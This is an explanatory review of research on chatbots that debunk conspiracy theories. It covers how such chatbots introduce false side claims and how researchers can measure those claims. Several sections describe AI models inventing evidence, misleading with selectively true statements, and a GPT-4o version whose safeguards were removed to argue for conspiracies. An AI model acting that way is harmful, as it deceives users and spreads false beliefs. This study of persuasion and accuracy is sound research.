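# Measuring the false beliefs people pick up when an AI corrects a misconception

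## What AI belief correction is and how it can teach new errors

AI belief correction means using a chatbot to talk someone out of a false belief. The person explains what they believe and why, and the chatbot answers with evidence and arguments against it. Researchers have tried this with vaccine hesitancy, climate change denial and, most prominently, conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people.

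In September 2024 a reporter for the German broadcaster DW tried one of these chatbots, DebunkBot, while pretending to think that NASA had faked the moon landings. DW's *AI can debunk conspiracy theories. Can it help your uncle?* (2024) reports that the chatbot mentioned the reflectors that Apollo astronauts left on the lunar surface. When the reporter pressed it on that point, the chatbot claimed, among other things, that rovers in 1969 were not advanced enough to have placed them.

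The correction is right, since astronauts did walk on the Moon. The rover detail is doubtful, because the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1 carried a reflector to the Moon in November 1970, sixteen months after the first landing. The claim is defensible if "in 1969" is read strictly, but anyone who concluded from it that only astronauts could have put a reflector there in that period would be wrong. The article also describes the reflectors as a means of communicating with mission control, but they bounce laser light back to Earth so that scientists can measure the distance to the Moon. The reporter was paraphrasing, so that error may be the reporter's or the AI's.

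The *focal belief* in this exchange, meaning the false belief that the conversation is meant to correct, is that the moon landings were faked. The AI's statements about the reflectors and the rovers, and any other factual statements it makes to support the correction, are *side claims*. If a side claim is wrong, the person can pick up a new false belief from it.

These errors arise from how the software works. DebunkBot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies then train the model further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The model tends to get widely repeated facts right. A date or measurement that few documents mention is harder to predict, and the model can state a wrong one as fluently as a right one. Researchers call these invented details hallucinations. Some chatbots search the web before answering,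 which helps, though a model can still misinterpret what it finds.

### The standard experiment

The standard way to test AI belief correction comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited Americans online and analysed data from 2,190 conspiracy believers across two main experiments.

Each participant first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, summarized the account in one sentence. The participant rated that sentence on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. This rating measures *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a statement. The researchers excluded people who did not describe an actual conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below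 50.

Some participants were then randomly assigned to discuss the theory with the model. It received each participant's own account and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing the theory. It could not search the web. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation ran for three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards the participant rated the same sentence again.

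The other participants formed a control group and had a conversation with the same structure about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. People who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. Without a control group, the researchers would have counted that drop as persuasion.

In the first experiment, belief in the focal theory fell by 21.4% among people who discussed it and by 1.0% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the falls were 19.4% and 2.9%, a difference of 12.3 points. Even among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points more than among their counterparts in the control group. Most people still believed their theory afterwards, but with less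 confidence. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had not changed detectably since the end of the conversation. About a third of the participants had dropped out by two months, but those who stayed had started with similar beliefs to those who left. The effect also remained large when the researchers assumed that people missing from the follow-up had returned to their original rating.

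These results concern only one sentence per person, so someone who left the conversation with a wrong date or a misremembered experiment would have scored as well as someone who did not. Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker review a sample of the AI's claims, and the fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true. However, the researchers did not ask participants in the questionnaires what they thought about those claims after the conversation.

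Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object more generally to judging these systems by users' attitude ratings before and after use. They want researchers to find out whether users verify the AI's claims, defer to them or weigh them critically. They also argue that participants should leave a study no worse off, "either informationally or psychologically". Their examples are people whom the chatbot angered or failed to persuade, but the standard also applies to people it did persuade. To check that those people are no worse informed, researchers need to know what else they came to believe.

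### Why the useful ingredient is also the risky one

If an AI persuaded people through warmth or clever phrasing, removing most of its facts would barely reduce the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possibilities like this in two experiments with 2,193 participants, removing suspected causes of the effect one at a time.

The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Its baseline conversation closely copied the 2024 design. In one variant, the researchers forbade the AI to use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or reasoned argument, but told it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI instead used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, it compared the moon-landing theory to a thrilling book or film. In another variant, the researchers asked the AI to give accurate information about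 the evidence and didn't mention persuading anyone.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in focal belief, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told only to inform | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

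Removing evidence and argument cut the effect by about two thirds, while removing the intent to persuade did not detectably weaken it. No variant removed rapport alone, but the AI put much less effort into rapport and common ground when told only to inform, and belief fell just as far. The baseline conversation worked again in the second experiment, which had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated topic.

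These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect, so rapport may still contribute modestly. The variant without evidence also left out the reasoning, so "facts" here means evidence, argument and citation together, which the researchers did not test separately.

An AI's correction can contain many claims that could be wrong. Costello and colleagues used one AI model to extract the specific factual claims from each conversation and another to sort them by type. A baseline conversation in the first experiment contained about 26 claims. Nearly half were specific empirical statements, such as that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag, or that the steel in the World Trade Center had reached a certain temperature. In the variant without evidence, a conversation contained about 7 claims, fewer than one of which was specific and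 empirical. The instruction to leave out evidence therefore removed most of the opportunities for factual error along with most of the correction.

If one claim in a hundred were false and errors fell at random, 23% of conversations with 26 claims would contain at least one false claim. Finding the actual error rate requires checking the claims. *Just the Facts* sorted some 58,000 claims across the two experiments by type, but did not record whether each one was true.

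Across conversations, the number of specific empirical claims was not associated with how far belief fell, but a larger share of logical claims was associated with larger falls. One such logical claim is that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. An argument like that depends on few details, so the details most likely to be wrong may not be the ones that persuade. This is only a correlation, though, and the 2024 paper raised the opposite worry, that hallucinations or lies might make for more compelling arguments than the truth does. If so, an AI that tries hard to persuade would be somewhat inclined towards errors that help its case.

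### From a false claim to a false belief

A false side claim does harm only if the AI makes it in a conversation that someone reads, the reader comes to believe it at least a little more than before, and the belief lasts. The belief also has to matter, for example by leading the person to make a bad decision, answer another question wrongly, or confidently repeat the claim to friends.

*Exposure* is the number of false side claims a person sees in a conversation. Researchers can measure it by fact-checking the conversation, without asking the person anything. *Uptake* is the rise in belief in a false side claim caused by seeing it in the conversation. Measuring uptake requires asking participants about the claim itself, so a study that asks only about the focal belief cannot measure it.

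The debunking experiments give only indirect evidence of uptake. Asked to explain their reaction, about a third of participants in the evidence-based versions of *Just the Facts* praised the AI's facts, its logic or its answers to their doubts, compared with 5% in the version without evidence. This shows that people notice the content, but not that they believe it. Some participants plainly believed very little. Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the 2024 experiments and found people dismissing the chatbot as naive or gullible, a machine that takes whatever it has read as true. People who see the chatbot this way probably reject its side claims along with the correction.

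When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of correction. The people who benefit most may therefore also be the most likely to accept an AI's errors, although nobody in these experiments tested that. In a supplementary sample of 101 people in the 2024 paper, participants also reported more trust in AI after the conversation than before it. That sample had no control group, so the rise is only suggestive. If it is real, an accurate correction could make people more likely to believe a false claim the AI makes later.

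The conversation may not train people to catch such claims either. The title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) states its main result. Discernment is the ability to tell true statements from false ones, rather than a general tendency to believe or doubt more.

The two-month follow-up is encouraging about whether the correction lasts, but its ratings of the focal belief don't show whether people also retain the other claims that came with the correction. People might remember the conclusion and forget the supporting details, in which case most collateral errors would fade while the benefit stayed. They might also remember a vivid detail better than the argument around it.

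Some researchers already consider the risk serious enough to correct an AI's false claims after an experiment. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Afterwards, participants read that they had probably encountered false claims, then talked with a fresh copy of a model instructed to identify and rebut each one. In the first three studies, only participants who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory got this treatment. In the fourth, those who had heard it argue against one got it too, which makes sense because a false claim can do harm even when it supports a correct conclusion.

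### What counts as a collateral false belief

A *collateral false belief* is a false belief, other than the focal one, that a person holds, or holds more strongly, because of the corrective conversation. Establishing that cause means comparing what the person believes after the conversation with what they would have believed without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so researchers have to compare groups. Some people see a claim, others do not, and everyone rates it.

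Suppose people who read the rover claim give it an average credence of 58 out of 100, and similar people who never saw it give it 45. The uptake is 13 points. The other 45 points don't come from reading the claim, since many people would guess that 1960s rovers were primitive. A rise from 10 to 23 would be the same uptake, even though most of those readers would still think the claim was probably false.

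Comparing the same person's ratings before and after is a poor substitute, because asking about an obscure rover beforehand tells the participant what to look out for. Ratings also drift on their own. In the control groups, belief in theories that nobody had discussed fell by 1% to 3%.

"Without the conversation" also needs a definition, because a person who never opens the chatbot might read an encyclopedia or watch another hoax video. Comparing the conversation with an unrelated chat, as in the 2024 design, isolates what the conversation adds to beliefs the person already had. It cannot show whether a careful article by a human would have corrected the misconception as well while teaching fewer errors.

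Collateral false beliefs come about in several ways, and a study that looks for only one will miss the others.

The simplest kind of new error is the adopted detail, where the AI states something false, such as a wrong year or a non-existent document, and the person believes it. Researchers can write a test question for this kind of error directly from the transcript.

A person can also form a false impression from statements that are each true, which is the effect of *paltering*. Suppose an AI is talking to someone who believes that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy, one of the most common theories in these experiments. It could truthfully reply that the Warren Commission found that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. If it didn't mention the congressional committee that concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, the person might conclude that every official inquiry had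 agreed. Later scientific reviews rejected the acoustic evidence the committee relied on, so the omission may not mislead the person about the assassination, but it does mislead them about the inquiries. A fact-checker who checked each claim in the reply would find no error, so the test question has to address the impression the person formed.

Losing a true belief falls under the same definition, because losing confidence in something true is the same as gaining confidence in its denial. The 2024 prompt instructed the AI to persuade people that their theory was unsupported, whatever the theory was. In the second experiment, 1.2% of participants had named something that really happened, such as MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Belief among them did not fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the AI had weakened true beliefs, ranging from a 39-point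 fall to a 52-point rise. The risk is probably greater for beliefs that mix truth and error. Someone who thinks that MKUltra never ended holds a doubtful belief that rests on a true one, and an overzealous correction could remove both. Among the 17 people with such mixed beliefs in the pooled evidence-based conversations of *Just the Facts*, the average rating hardly changed, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

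Finally, a person can reach a true conclusion for a false reason. The DW reporter's alter ego might have accepted the moon landings because of the false claim that no rover could have placed the reflectors. This would count as a complete success on the focal scale. But the person may waver on learning about Lunokhod 1, and may feel deceived. They may also apply the same false reason to other questions. How often this happens is unknown. The persistence of the 2024 effect suggests that corrected beliefs are not easily reversed, though the researchers did not later challenge the reasons behind them.

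### Simplifications and disputed facts

The prompts in these experiments told the AI to use simple language that an average person could understand. Simplification is therefore part of the treatment, and counting every rounded number as a falsehood would greatly overstate the harm.

To decide whether a simplification teaches a new error, researchers can ask what a person who believed it would go on to get wrong. "The Moon has no air" is not strictly true, because a trace of gas surrounds it, but it should not count as teaching an error, because someone who believes it will correctly predict how flags and parachutes behave there. DebunkBot told the DW reporter that NASA plans its flights to avoid the most intense regions of radiation around the Earth, which is a fair summary. If it had said that the astronauts met no radiation at all, that should count, because a listener could reasonably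 conclude that radiation is no concern in space travel. The researchers should then write a test question about radiation and space travel before they see anyone's answers.

Disputed claims need to be scored differently, because there is no agreed truth to score against. The 2024 experiment's list of 15 supposedly false theories included the statement that the Chinese government produced COVID-19 under laboratory conditions. That statement combines the open question of where the virus came from with an accusation of deliberate manufacture, for which the case is far weaker. Marking a participant wrong for giving the whole statement a credence of 40 would be hard to defend. Researchers can still judge how accurately the AI describes the evidence. If the AI says scientists have ruled out a laboratory accident, that is false wherever the virus came from, because they have not ruled it out.

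Timing adds to the difficulty because the evidence about recent events can change. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested corrective conversations about conspiracy theories on recent events, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. During an investigation, an AI can report the available evidence faithfully and turn out to be wrong a month later. It therefore makes sense to record both whether the claim matched the evidence on the day of the conversation and whether it matches the evidence now. We can use the first record to judge whether the AI erred and the second to judge whether people have been left with a false belief.

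The focal belief has to be checked with the same care. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had a web-searching AI model assess how true each participant's theory was. It labelled 70% of the theories in the first experiment and 73% in the second as false or mostly false, and the rest as partly true, plausible or too vague to check. When the researchers kept only the false ones, the baseline fall in the first experiment grew from 11.0 to 13.4 points, so people with better-founded beliefs seem to have moved less. For more than a quarter of the participants, then, it was debatable whether a lower rating was an improvement.

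## Checking what the AI said

Researchers can measure uptake only for claims they know to be false, so they first have to find the false claims in the transcripts, which takes six steps.

1. Draw a random sample of conversations, including ones about obscure theories.
2. Split each of the AI's replies into separate factual claims.
3. Set aside whatever nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and vague generalities.
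4. Compare each remaining claim with reliable sources.
5. If software does the comparing, have people check some of the same claims to learn how often the software errs.
6. Report the share of claims that are false, and also the number of false claims per conversation.

Splitting an AI's answer into separate claims can change whether a claim is judged true. Suppose an AI says federal investigators found that the steel in the World Trade Center had reached 1,000°C. A checker has to find out whether the investigators gave that figure and, if so, whether it describes the steel or the air around it. If the software that extracts the claims shortens this one to "temperatures reached 1,000°C", it may turn an error into a true statement. Each extracted claim should therefore keep the number, what it describes and the source the AI gave for it.

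### One claim from start to finish

In a test of everyday chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a false story about King Charles and the mayor of London. But it also claimed that the King had sometimes intervened in how London is run and had voiced concern about the mayor's policies, which Full Fact counted as an error.

The story is the focal belief here, and the addition contains two side claims that need to be checked separately. One is that the King has intervened in London's affairs. A lenient checker might accept this because in 2009, as Prince of Wales, Charles objected to the design of a large development at Chelsea Barracks in London. A strict checker would reject it because he was not yet king and a complaint about one building site is hardly an intervention in the city's affairs. Two independent checkers could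 easily disagree, and the researchers would want to know that before putting the claim in a test.

The other side claim, about the mayor's policies, is more misleading. By convention, British monarchs stay out of party politics, and anyone who believed Gemini would think this one had broken that convention. The claim is also hard to check because Gemini gave no date or occasion, so the checker has to search for any such instance and find none. If the software keeps only specific claims, it might drop this one as too vague, and the error would never appear in the results.

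In an easier case from Full Fact's test, the chatbot Grok falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". A made-up quotation is specific enough to pass any filter, and searching for its words will usually show that it is fake. Automated checks probably catch such errors more reliably than vague insinuations like Gemini's.

Once the claim has been checked, the researchers can turn it into a test question, such as whether King Charles has criticized the London mayor's policies. They would put the question to people who read Gemini's reply and to matched controls who had not seen the claim.

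### What a clean sample of 128 claims can show

The best-known accuracy figure for AI debunking is 99.2%, from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues. They hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations, drawn from each of the 11 major clusters of conspiracy theories in their data. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

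Finding no false claims in a sample of 128 is good evidence against a high error rate. If one claim in ten had been false, the sample would almost certainly have contained several. It is weaker evidence that errors are very rare. When a sample of *n* independent items contains no errors, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate at 3/*n*, which here is 3/128, or about 2.3%. Counting the misleading claim as an error raises the limit to about 3.7%.

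The claims were not independent, however. When a model knows little about a topic, it is likely to make several mistakes in the same conversation, so a dozen claims from one conversation provide less information than a dozen from different conversations. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of claims per conversation, and *ρ* measures how strongly claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

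For example, suppose the fact-checker read one conversation from each cluster, which makes *m* about 11.6, and suppose *ρ* is 0.1. The 128 claims would then be worth about 62 independent ones, and the upper limit would be 4.8%. We can also count conversations instead of claims. If none of 11 conversations contained a false claim, up to 24% of all such conversations could still contain one.

Costello and colleagues describe the checked conversations as representative examples of the major clusters, which is different from a random sample of everything the AI said. About 29% of the theories in their data fitted no cluster. These theories were more idiosyncratic, so language models probably have less training data on them and may be more likely to make up details. Only one person did the checking, so we also don't know how often a second fact-checker would have disagreed.

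To support their result, the researchers cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated 2.5% of its claims when summarizing text. But a model summarizing a document has the facts in front of it, whereas this debunker had to recall them.

Estimating a false-claim rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 independent claims. If clustering halves the effective sample size, it would take about 3,000, or some 240 conversations of the usual length. That is manageable, but too much reading for one fact-checker with a small budget, which is why later studies have used software.

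### An automated check on thousands of conversations

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports the largest check of this kind that covers debunking. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. Each conversation opened with the participant's own description of the theory and could include up to ten messages from the participant.

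The first three studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The first used a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training, and the second used the standard model. In both, the prompt explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence for whichever side it was arguing. In the third, the researchers withdrew that permission and added a *truth constraint*, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

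A small OpenAI model split each reply into factual claims, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric. It then sorted the claims into six categories, and the researchers kept only specific, verifiable statements. The model also labelled each claim as supporting or opposing the theory. Sonar Pro, Perplexity's web-searching model, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted scores below 40 as false. Their published rates cover only claims that support the side the AI had to argue.

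The table shows the results for conversations in which GPT-4o argued against the conspiracy theory. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one assumes that errors are independent.

| Version of GPT-4o | Claims per conversation | Share scored as false | False claims per conversation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, invention permitted | 12.9 | 11.8% | 1.52 | 80% |
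| Standard, invention permitted | 12.6 | 4.5% | 0.57 | 44% |
| Standard, truth constraint | 12.0 | 4.0% | 0.48 | 39% |

The standard model's 4.5% comes from a debunker that had permission to make things up, which no responsible operator would give. Without that permission, the rate was only slightly lower, at 4.0%. The two figures come from separate studies with different participants, so the gap is approximate. Still, GPT-4o seems to have made little use of the permission when it was arguing for the truth. The 4.0% probably reflects both honest mistakes by GPT-4o and mistakes by the checker.

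The fourth study again allowed the models to invent evidence, this time using the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. When they were told to argue for a conspiracy theory, the share of false claims was 3.6% for GPT-5.2, 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. The main text gives no matching figures for debunking, and they can't be inferred from these, because a model that invents evidence for a false theory may not need to invent any against it, as GPT-4o's results suggest. GPT-5.2's low figure doesn't show that its debunking was accurate either, because it usually argued against the theory despite the instruction, and the measure covers only claims in the theory's favour.

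### Errors per claim and errors per conversation

Only 4.5% of the chatbot's claims were false, but at 12.6 claims per conversation, a person sees an average of 0.57 false claims and has a 44% chance of seeing at least one. Someone deciding whether to offer the chatbot to the public needs these figures as well as the rate per claim.

The average does not depend on whether errors are independent, but the 44% does. If false claims always came in threes, the average would still be 0.57, but only 19% of conversations would contain any. Each set of three would probably be about the same poorly documented theory, so it would make sense to keep the AI away from certain topics. That would achieve little if errors were spread evenly. Studies should therefore report how many conversations contained no false claims, one, two and so on.

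People also see more false claims when the replies are longer. The AI wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first of the GPT-4o studies and about 1,250 in the next two. The newer models wrote about 2,580. If a newer model made as many claims per word as standard GPT-4o and got 4.5% of them wrong, the average person would see about 1.2 false claims instead of 0.57. The model would have to halve its error rate to bring that number back down to 0.57.

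All these counts miss some errors. In the fourth study, the software extracted 60,979 claims, and the researchers checked 31,769, a little over half. Many of the rest were harmless truisms or value judgements, but the researchers also discarded inferences and vague generalities, which could have included Gemini's remark about the King. The published rates also exclude claims that favour the other side. If a debunker falsely concedes that a government report admitted a cover-up, the error isn't counted because it supports the conspiracy theory. Yet a user may be especially ready to believe it because it agrees with what they already suspected.

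### When the checker is wrong

Software that checks claims misses some false claims and flags some true ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of false claims it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of true claims it passes. When nearly all claims are true, most of the flagged claims can be true even if specificity is only slightly below 100%.

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 4% of claims. If *p* is the true share of false claims, the flags should add up as follows:

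0.04 = 0.80 × *p* + 0.03 × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p*, the share of claims that are actually false, gives 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 13 would be false, and the checker would catch about 10 of them. It would also flag about 30 of the 987 true ones. About three in four flags would be false alarms, and the reported rate would be about three times the real one.

These values are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. With the same 4% of claims flagged, a specificity of 99% would imply that 3.8% of claims were false, and a specificity of 96% would imply that none were. For the truth-constrained GPT-4o, a rate of 1.3% would mean that one conversation in seven contains a false claim, while a rate of 4% would mean that almost two in five do.

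False alarms from the automated checker may explain much of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 results. If 4.5% of claims were really false, a sample of 128 independent claims would contain no false ones only about three times in a thousand. At 1.3%, this would happen about one time in five, so both results could be roughly right if the checker flagged too many claims. The two checks also differed in the model, the prompt and the choice of conversations, any of which could account for some of the gap.

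To settle this, we need to know how well Sonar Pro performs on claims like these. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* relies on the validation in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which covered political conversations. But a checker that does well on claims about economic policy may do worse on claims about the contents of declassified files. An overall agreement rate would not be enough either, because if 1.3% of claims are false, software that rates every claim true will agree with a perfect fact-checker 98.7% of the time.

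Human checking is manageable if researchers choose carefully which claims to check. In the example above, people could review all 40 flagged claims per 1,000 to remove the false alarms, then check a random sample of the 960 unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the software missed. This is much less work than measuring specificity directly, because people would have to judge about 1,100 true claims to estimate a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point.

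Checkers that search the web may also read the same bad pages that misled the debunker. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). On such topics, the checker could repeat the debunker's mistake and pass a false claim. Human reviewers should therefore give extra attention to subjects with few reliable sources.

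Researchers also have to decide whether to count a claim as false when a check finds no support for it. NPR describes a Washington University in St. Louis study of the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. About one in nine of the summaries' factual claims lacked support in the sources they cited. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. A study that treated every unsupported claim as false would greatly overstate the number of errors, since many unsupported claims are true.

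### True claims that mislead

Even a perfect claim checker would miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Conspiracy theorists often do this, and so did the AI when the researchers asked it to argue for conspiracy theories. They later analyzed the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations whose claims were most accurate on average. Belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points with the unguarded GPT-4o and by 11.5 points with the standard one, compared with about 12 to 14 points across all pro-conspiracy conversations in those two studies. Under the truth constraint, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter.

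This evidence is limited because each group contained only about 100 conversations, some of which may have included a few false claims, and the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. The truth constraint gives some independent support, since an AI told to be truthful still moved people towards conspiracy theories. Together, the results suggest that a conversation can lead someone to a false conclusion even if a fact-checker would find very little wrong with it.

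An AI arguing for the correct side can also mislead people, on a smaller scale, by selecting the facts that help its case. For example, a reply about the Kennedy assassination might cite the Warren Commission but leave out the 1979 congressional finding.

To catch errors like this, researchers can show a complete reply to people who know little about the topic and ask them to write down what they conclude from it. A fact-checker then checks those conclusions as if the AI had stated them. An expert can also look for missing facts that would change what the reader believes. Both methods are slower than checking claims one by one and rely more on judgement, so they suit a subsample of conversations.

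### Why tests of everyday chatbots disagree

Most people who ask an AI about a rumour use an ordinary chatbot, with no special prompt. Two tests published in August 2026 seem to conflict on how well chatbots handle false claims. Full Fact listed 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini. NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, and found that six popular chatbots debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia about three-quarters of the time.

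The most important difference is that Full Fact reported a count of errors and NPR reported a rate. Full Fact did not give the total number of answers it collected, so its 39 errors could be a large or small share of them. NPR's team wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories, a neutral one, such as whether an event had happened, and one that assumed it had. The team put all 30 questions to each chatbot, for a total of 180 answers.

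The tasks also differed. Many of Full Fact's questions were about pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini misidentified an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Answering these questions correctly requires recognizing a fake or tracing an old clip, which is harder than finding an article about a rumour. Full Fact also used the models through the developer interface, where they may lack features of the public apps. All of NPR's chatbots could search the web, and NewsGuard's researchers had already investigated every story.

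The two teams also used different standards for a good answer. NPR asked whether the chatbot rejected the false story at the outset, whether it analysed the story or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three tests counted as a debunking, and NPR did not check every sentence. Gemini's reply about the King would probably have passed because it rejected the false story, but Full Fact recorded it as an error because of what Gemini added. NPR's standard is reasonable for testing whether chatbots spread propaganda, but it can't show whether people pick up new errors from a successful correction.

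Some of the answers that NPR counted as failures also contained errors of this kind. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a fake video that imitated its branding. Meta AI warned in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. A reader who dismissed the story because of this warning might still believe that a respected magazine had printed it.

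Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate benchmark, provides more systematic evidence. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated information as if it were current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. So a chatbot can get the main point right and the details wrong. However, these were factual questions, and the chatbots were not trying to change anyone's mind. The answers also varied from day to day, so a single reply is a poor guide to what other users will see.

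Results from one setting may not hold in another. NPR asked its questions only in English. When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on false claims spread by Chinese state media and pro-China accounts, the error rate was 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin. Web search does not guarantee accuracy. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers and never declined to respond. A year earlier, before many of them could search the web, they had declined 31% of the time and repeated false claims about half as often. NPR's better figure from 2026 does not show a trend, because it comes from different stories and a different scoring method.

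NPR's transcripts could also help measure side claims. About 135 of the 180 answers counted as successful debunkings. Checking those answers claim by claim would show how often an ordinary chatbot adds a new error while rejecting a false story, as Gemini did.

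## How readily people believe a chatbot's incidental errors

As of December 2026, no published debunking study seems to have asked participants whether they believed the AI's own false side claims. The closest candidates are experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (another version of the same paper), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) scored the truth of individual claims. But the outcomes they describe are belief in the theory, willingness to post about it, trust in AI and ratings of the AI's arguments, not belief in the claims themselves.

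A second near miss involves an AI that argued for the truth but got a detail wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had GPT-5 argue for assigned answers to questions about science, probability and logic. When the assigned answer was correct, the model still made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations, usually one wrong detail in an otherwise sound argument. Nearly half of these cases came from a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The model repeatedly got the height of Mount Everest at that scale wrong, in one example giving 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm.

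This is the kind of side claim that matters here, and a test question for it would be easy to write. But the researchers recorded whether people changed their answer about the billiard ball, not how tall they now thought the mountain would be. The 4.8% rate is also far below those estimated for debunking conversations, probably because the exchanges in this study were short and the questions were closer to textbook material.

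How readily people believe such errors therefore has to be inferred from studies of other situations.

### Errors planted in lessons

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring the harm. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever the learner was studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook or a search engine at any time. Each reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

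Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Someone might skim past an error or not bother to report it, so a missing report doesn't show that they believed it. Performance on the practice problems is better evidence. Participants who encountered the errors answered 25% to 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% among those whose chatbot made no errors.

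That is a very large effect, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one in a debunking conversation. Li and colleagues planted errors in the material the practice problems covered, so a learner who accepted an error was likely to get the problem wrong. People also go to a tutor to learn from it, whereas a conspiracy believer may be looking for errors in what the chatbot says. Some learners may have copied the chatbot's method without believing it was correct. The design was also quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could account for part of the gap.

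The interviews help explain why so few people caught the errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is a sensible way to save time, but it fails when the reader knows little about the subject. Learners with less prior knowledge did have larger drops in performance.

A trial from the same year seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve maths problems to one of four conditions. Three groups received a language model's feedback, which was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a control group received none. Learners improved significantly whether the feedback was always accurate or always wrong, and both groups gained more than the control group.

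The researchers suggest that people learned from feedback that was always wrong because they noticed the errors and worked harder. Learners who got this feedback spent more time on the task and felt more confused than those who got no feedback. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Finding the flaw in a bad solution is also maths practice. The tests before and after used identical questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. Seeing the questions twice doesn't seem to explain all of the gains, though, because the control group also saw them twice and improved less.

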